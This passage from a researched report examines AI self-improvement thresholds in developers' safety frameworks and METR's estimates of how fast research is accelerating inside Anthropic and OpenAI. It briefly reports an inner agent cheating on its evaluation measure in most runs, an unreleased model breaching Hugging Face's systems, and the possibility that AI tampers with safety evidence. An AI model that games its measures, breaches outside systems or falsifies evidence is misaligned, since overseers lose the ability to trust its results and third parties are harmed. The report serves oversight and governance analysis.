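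The outer agent judged each version on a hidden measure that the inner agent could not manipulate. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) credits this with reducing the inner agent's cheating from 63% to 34%, without any instruction to cheat less. That is still high, but the drop is encouraging after PostTrainBench, where agents could see the scores they were trying to raise.

AIDE² therefore shows that an agent can improve research software over several rounds and outdo human experts at it. But according to Huxiu, nobody has shown that the improved system is better at improving another version. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a swap test, but it doesn't show this either, because the original and updated improvers got almost the same results.

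## What level of self-improvement do safety frameworks treat as dangerous?

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make its models dangerous and what precautions it will take when those abilities appear. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger precautions begin. Developers have tied their thresholds for self-improvement to how much of their researchers' work AI could do and how fast AI is advancing. Self-play experiments measure neither directly, so relating their results to a threshold requires further assumptions.

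Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. The table also covers the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

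| Threshold | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all the company's research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Tighter security, fuller logging, alignment tests, public risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
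| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | As above | Development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security and a written safety case |
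| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | As above | As above, with stricter security |
| EU code | Risk levels that each developer defines for itself | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | More safeguards, or no release |

The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. It lists self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI without people, among the possible sources of that risk. The code does not set a figure for how much self-improvement is dangerous. Developers set their own risk levels, which must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the developer's model can already do.

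None of these definitions includes a test of self-play or self-generated data. OpenAI's closest measure is the RSI Index, which tests performance on research tasks and is not part of the threshold.

### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic reaches its threshold by the first route if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If those people cost $500 million a year, models that could replace them for $2.5 billion a year would still meet the threshold.

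The second route concerns the pace of AI progress and has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

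Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined "effective scaleup" of 9×. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a year at double pace brings about 81×, rather than 18×.

This standard is demanding for a self-improvement loop because the loop doesn't produce more chips. If computing power still grows only 3× in the year, algorithms have to supply the other 27×, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress, the part of the work that AI can most easily speed up, would therefore have to go three times as fast.

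Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some readers thought the February 2026 version might refer to doubling researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to reach because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. An April revision ruled out that reading. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace because easy ideas had run out, but AI research tools brought it back to normal. Although AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, Anthropic would not count this, because the trend gives no reason to expect acceleration.

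Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, and systematically test its models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished another of the planned measures in October, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with outside bug hunters at getting past its biological weapons filters, so the measure does more to prevent misuse than to keep AI research under control.

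The policy's recommendations for the whole industry at this point are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that no insider, including the chief executive, and no outside group, even a state-backed one, could steal or misuse the model, and that the model has not acquired dangerous goals. Since AI may by then have done much of the safety analysis, the developer should also consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. It does commit to delaying its work, where necessary, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to a comparable model, or if every competitor that is close has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

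### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's framework treats its High level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By that point, the company should have made real progress on the safeguards it will need at Critical. The only precaution specific to High self-improvement is stronger security against theft and tampering. High cyber ability also requires safeguards against misuse and, when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, against the model's own misbehaviour.

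Either of two indicators is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which could exist before progress visibly sped up. The lagging indicator is the speed-up itself, for example an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in four weeks.

Each decision starts with automated tests, where reaching a preset score suggests that a model may have reached a given level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and may ask for deeper study. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can reject it. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

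OpenAI may well be right that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High, since a single job like Sol's post-training of Luna falls far short of a capable assistant for every researcher. But the framework gives no measurable threshold, such as a number of hours saved, that would let an outsider check. The company is also trying to build something close to its own leading indicator. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement loop.

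A cybersecurity finding has shown what Critical means in practice, but no self-improvement finding has done so yet. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, Astra. It had already learned that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, held back its largest planned run, and required stricter isolation and monitoring. Some Astra training that met the new requirements continued.

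In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model, and set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. A Critical rating therefore halts work on a model only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. However, the company acted before it was sure, and if it did the same for self-improvement, precautions would begin considerably earlier.

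### From a loop experiment to a threshold decision

Suppose a self-play loop passes every check described earlier. It improves a model on sealed tests, in several complete runs, with little human input. By Amdahl's law, the effect on the pace of AI development depends first on how much of the work the loop replaces. If writing and checking training problems takes a fifth of the time between one model generation and the next, removing that work makes development only 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the pace would mean removing half of the time, and a fivefold speed-up would mean removing 80%. (A loop could also contribute by making each generation better than it would otherwise have been.)

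The gain also has to be in abilities that matter for AI research. A training loop that makes a model excellent at competition maths may do little to help it choose experiments or work out why a run failed. Tests of research tasks, such as debugging and post-training, are closer to what the thresholds describe.

A gain that was still growing at the end of a long run, with few human repairs, would matter most for forecasting future progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on its expectations about future models. Forecasts of slower progress often assume that human-written data or human labour will run short, and such a gain would weaken that assumption. It could not trigger OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires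 months of actual acceleration.

A plateau in a small model is much weaker evidence in the other direction. As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is within a year of doubling its pace, and that an unsaturated loop is three times as likely if the developer is that close. Finding one raises the chance to 43%. Suppose also that loops on small models level off 90% of the time when the developer is far from the threshold and 80% of the time when it is close. A plateau then lowers the chance only from 20% to 18%, because a plateau was likely in either case.

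Training loops on small models often level off for reasons that larger models might overcome. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and the same caution should apply to a single training loop. A plateau would be reassuring only if it appeared in a developer's strongest models, with a good verifier and despite serious attempts to get past it. Even then, it would rule out only that kind of loop, because a developer could also reach the threshold without self-play, for instance with agents that write training code and run experiments.

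### Where an early warning could sit

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences. From March 2025 the policy had such a threshold, AI R&D-4, which covered the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

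Early versions of the policy also included a safety margin. Tests were supposed to show that a model would remain below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because evaluators could not confidently predict how large the margin should be. If effective compute grows 9× a year, a sixfold increase takes almost ten months (log 6 / log 9 is about 0.82 of a year). If progress accelerates to double that pace, it takes under five. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a model could use up the whole margin between one report and the next.

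Loop experiments could provide an earlier signal. One possible signal is that a loop run on one of a developer's strongest models is still improving performance on sealed research tasks when its planned budget runs out. The result would have to hold in several complete runs without human repairs. A swap test showing that later versions were better at making improvements would justify a stronger response. The first response could be limited to an independent rerun, a longer run under close monitoring, more frequent reports and an early start on security. Many such gains would never speed up research much, so there would be false alarms, but a developer can tolerate them if they lead only to extra testing.

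OpenAI has since moved towards a check on training itself. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Self-play is usually a form of reinforcement learning, so this rule would cover it directly at a frontier developer, even if no one had yet measured a change in the pace of research. The guidelines are still early, and OpenAI is working on a framework to formalize them.

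### Is OpenAI's Critical level badly designed?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three criticisms. The first is that the level triggers too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress has accumulated. That figure depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring 15 months of progress and seven months bring almost three years. With a new generation every four weeks, seven months would also bring about seven generations of models.

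OpenAI's framework offers some protection against this. The research-agent indicator could trigger Critical earlier, and the framework calls for extreme caution with models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical. The High threshold comes earlier still, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that models below High aren't frightening in this category. One reason to wait for a sustained speed-up is that a single unusually quick release might be luck. But the research-agent indicator requires a "superhuman" agent, and thousands of copies of a merely competent one might speed up research a great deal without meeting that bar.

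The critique also points out that Anthropic chose a twofold speed-up where OpenAI chose a fivefold one. In Anthropic's example, a year at five times the normal pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000×, compared with 81× at twice the pace. But Anthropic's threshold leads to more security, monitoring and reporting, while OpenAI's leads to a halt, and a company might reasonably demand more evidence before it halts. The weakness in OpenAI's design is the wide gap between High and Critical, where a company could triple its pace of progress and the self-improvement rules would require only stronger security.

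The second criticism is that OpenAI certifies its own models. Self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card for which no outside evaluator had tested the model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other groups would work inside the company. Their assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which matter for safety at any level of ability, but don't give the groups a say in whether a model has reached High or Critical for self-improvement.

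Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model that the company itself judges to be over the automated-research threshold and the published version leaves out important information. Zinner notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 places that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty, although Anthropic says that it has met the threshold as a company. It is therefore unclear whether that company-level judgement makes a review of the next report compulsory. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

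Voluntary reviews have still been critical. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Well-informed people can disagree about the same evidence, so it matters who makes the final decision.

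The third criticism, that nobody can measure the level, is the hardest to answer. OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or explained how to tell whether two improvements are the same size. The step from o1 to o3 might look large on competition maths and small on writing, so a company could choose the measure that suited it.

The critique proposes a halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This threshold would be easier to audit than "several months" of generational progress. It would also be expensive to measure, since a test with 50 two-month tasks, each attempted by three people for comparison, would take 25 person-years of work. And a long time horizon shows that a model can finish long tasks, but not necessarily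 that AI research has sped up.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of limits and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each one. It suggests another measure, perplexity, as one of several tests of when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish progress made by AI from progress that comes from using more chips. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be.

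### The case for flexible thresholds

Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance and found that this worked badly. When it dropped the practice in 2024, it argued that fixed tests may miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Self-play research supports the argument against fixed tests. A threshold based on R-Zero's maths scores would have measured formatting and sharpening as well as any new ability, so a developer could have raised the score without changing how dangerous the model was.

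The current policy instead requires a convincing argument that a system is safe. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, welcomes the new reports for their openness but points out that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. The group fears that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, adds that the old commitments were less binding than they looked because the company could always revise them.

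Flexible thresholds are risky because a company can change them as it gets close to meeting them. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold by excluding cases where the overall pace was steady. It still declared the threshold met four months later, so the change did not let it avoid the threshold in this case. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, might behave differently.

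Developers could keep their judgement flexible while committing in advance to run a particular loop experiment at set intervals, publish the full curve, and explain in writing any decision that goes against the result. The rules on pace are still changing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing separate policy proposals on how quickly AI development should proceed, since rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

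## What have measurements of acceleration inside AI developers found?

The thresholds for self-improvement depend on how fast a whole company is progressing, which no experiment on a single training loop can measure. METR tried to measure this directly during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free access to its models.

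In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon go from failing most of its problems to solving most of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method for comparing people who took different exams. Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In a simple version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

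1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. When the score is already 95%, another unit adds only 3 points, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated ability. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. To detect acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, so the last year produced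 roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

The choice of breakpoint can change the ratio a great deal. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated the ratio for Claude Mythos Preview with two different breakpoints. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio was 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

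The ratio also depends on every index point taking the same proportional increase in effective compute. Anthropic's policy measures a doubling in terms of effective compute, so a doubled slope on the index would not otherwise match it.

### How firm is the figure?

The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace.

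Both could also have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user refitted METR's points and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched them quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump from building a larger model might not happen again.

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

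The blogger nostalgebraist (in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) suggests a third explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have adopted the same method later. This would also help explain the figure of 1.4, because the earlier period already included OpenAI's faster growth.

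Some independent evidence supports the idea that a new training method can accelerate progress. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that acceleration. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks they explain much less of the pace a year later.

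An index of general ability may also miss what matters most for self-improvement. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. But the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

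METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If that pace has exactly doubled, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7.

The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders can't retrace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which removes one rival explanation. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

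Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. That check could have mattered because moving chips from safety work to capabilities would speed up progress without any help from AI.

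One can try to estimate AI's contribution from public figures instead. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) warned in July that code output is difficult to convert into research productivity, but one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, made an attempt as a personal view. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and used a standard economic formula:

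research output = (code output)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because some of the extra code may be verbose or barely useful.

Speeding up researchers speeds up the whole company by less, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speeds up by the labour gain raised to the power 0.55, so a labour gain of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast. Faster research speeds up improvements in algorithms but not growth in the supply of chips. If algorithms and chips normally contribute equally to progress, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, the overall pace would be about 1.4 times normal.

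*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backward from overall progress to researcher productivity. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If AI is roughly doubling overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as they would without it. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour gain must be the square of the algorithmic gain, so researchers must be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers are currently about ten times as productive.

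The gap between 2.5 and 10 is large, even though the first figure is for the spring and the second is for the autumn. Cotra notes that the higher figure is close to what some Anthropic staff said in informal polls, where answers went as high as 12. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. That caution was justified, because experienced programmers in an earlier METR study believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

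### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's position changed considerably within nine months. Its February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR reviewed the report in May and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

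In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its public August risk report, it said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

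Around the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from its current models.

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether the observed pace has doubled. The policy's baseline adds to the uncertainty because it is the fastest rate Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, which could be higher than the average for the period METR used. Anthropic did not have to resolve either problem because the policy also counts expected progress. Outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a measurement, but waiting for certainty would have delayed the precautions until well after the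 acceleration had begun.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of measure. The company reported how well each of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed set of its own internal code after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity used in the model-collapse experiments, and lower values mean better predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

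Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article on METR's later work.

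This does not mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, since neither ECI nor METR's own index of abilities shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, is that models also differ in how well they use long answers. A model can get better benchmark results by reasoning even if its predictions after pretraining have barely changed.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly notes that pretraining scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

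The break may also have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Its next model combined two years of ordinary human research, and the company had spare computing power to scale up further. OpenAI's president had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has caught up with its backlog. A continued fall at the same rate through 2027 would count against it.

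OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, which may have affected the scores. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which the company published on 4 December. The bend in Anthropic's curve is less clear than in OpenAI's, perhaps because its loss had not flattened out beforehand. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

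### Can the effect of self-play be separated out?

None of these measurements isolates self-play or self-generated data. Pretraining loss can't capture the effect of self-play during reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. AECI reflects every cause of progress together. If a company's self-play loops began to work much better, its capability scores would rise while its pretraining loss stayed flat, but ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written problems produces the same pattern.

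METR's 80% figure doesn't isolate the effect of self-play or self-generated training data either. "Due to AI" could cover agents that write training code, agents that run experiments, and models that generate problems for other models. The public assessment has no separate figures for each stage of training. It rules out faster growth in compute as the cause, but doesn't separate the effects of a larger staff or better human ideas.

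A developer could separate these causes with a set of smaller training runs. Suppose it trains the same model four times, with and without self-generated problems and with and without the other improvements from the past year. The scores might look like this:

| | Human-written problems only | Self-generated problems added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's methods | 50 | 54 |
| This year's methods | 58 | 66 |

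Self-generated problems add 4 points to the old methods and 8 to the new ones, so no single share of the improvement can be credited to them. The experiment would still give a range, which no one outside the companies has now. It would need the usual controls on compute and human repairs.

Measuring the effect of coding help requires a different experiment, because coding help affects how quickly researchers find new methods. METR found that developers had become too attached to AI to accept a trial in which some worked without it. A company could instead give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest and compare what the two groups achieve. Kwa also asks for better measures of the code itself, since counting merged lines does not distinguish a core training component from an unnecessary dashboard.

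### Will the pace keep rising?

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about language-model training, argues that self-improvement is real but won't become a runaway process. He says recursive improvement has three requirements: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement makes the next one bigger, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three. As developers add agents and computing power, more of the work becomes repetition, and AI systems become harder to improve as they grow more complex.

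Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, particularly in achieving it without damaging other abilities. The agents on PostTrainBench were not required to preserve other abilities.

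Lambert made this argument in March 2026, before METR's assessment, but the assessment doesn't refute it. Lambert expected at least a year of rapid progress, then a trend that looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve. METR fitted a straight line to the period after October 2025, so its result shows a higher pace but can't show whether the pace is still rising. METR also measured well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to do best.

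Cotra thinks further acceleration is more likely, because better models will speed up researchers even more, and they will then build better models sooner. If the gains compound this way, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also reasons that ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double.

Growth in computing power also speeds up research. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year even if AI helps no more than it does now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Forecasters have also been too cautious recently. According to Mowshowitz,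 Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Anthropic's index could help distinguish these views in 2027. If it keeps rising by about 29 points a year while the company's models improve and its computing power grows, Lambert's friction is probably offsetting the extra help from AI. If it rises by 40 or 50 points instead, the gains are more likely to be compounding, unless computing power has also started to grow faster.
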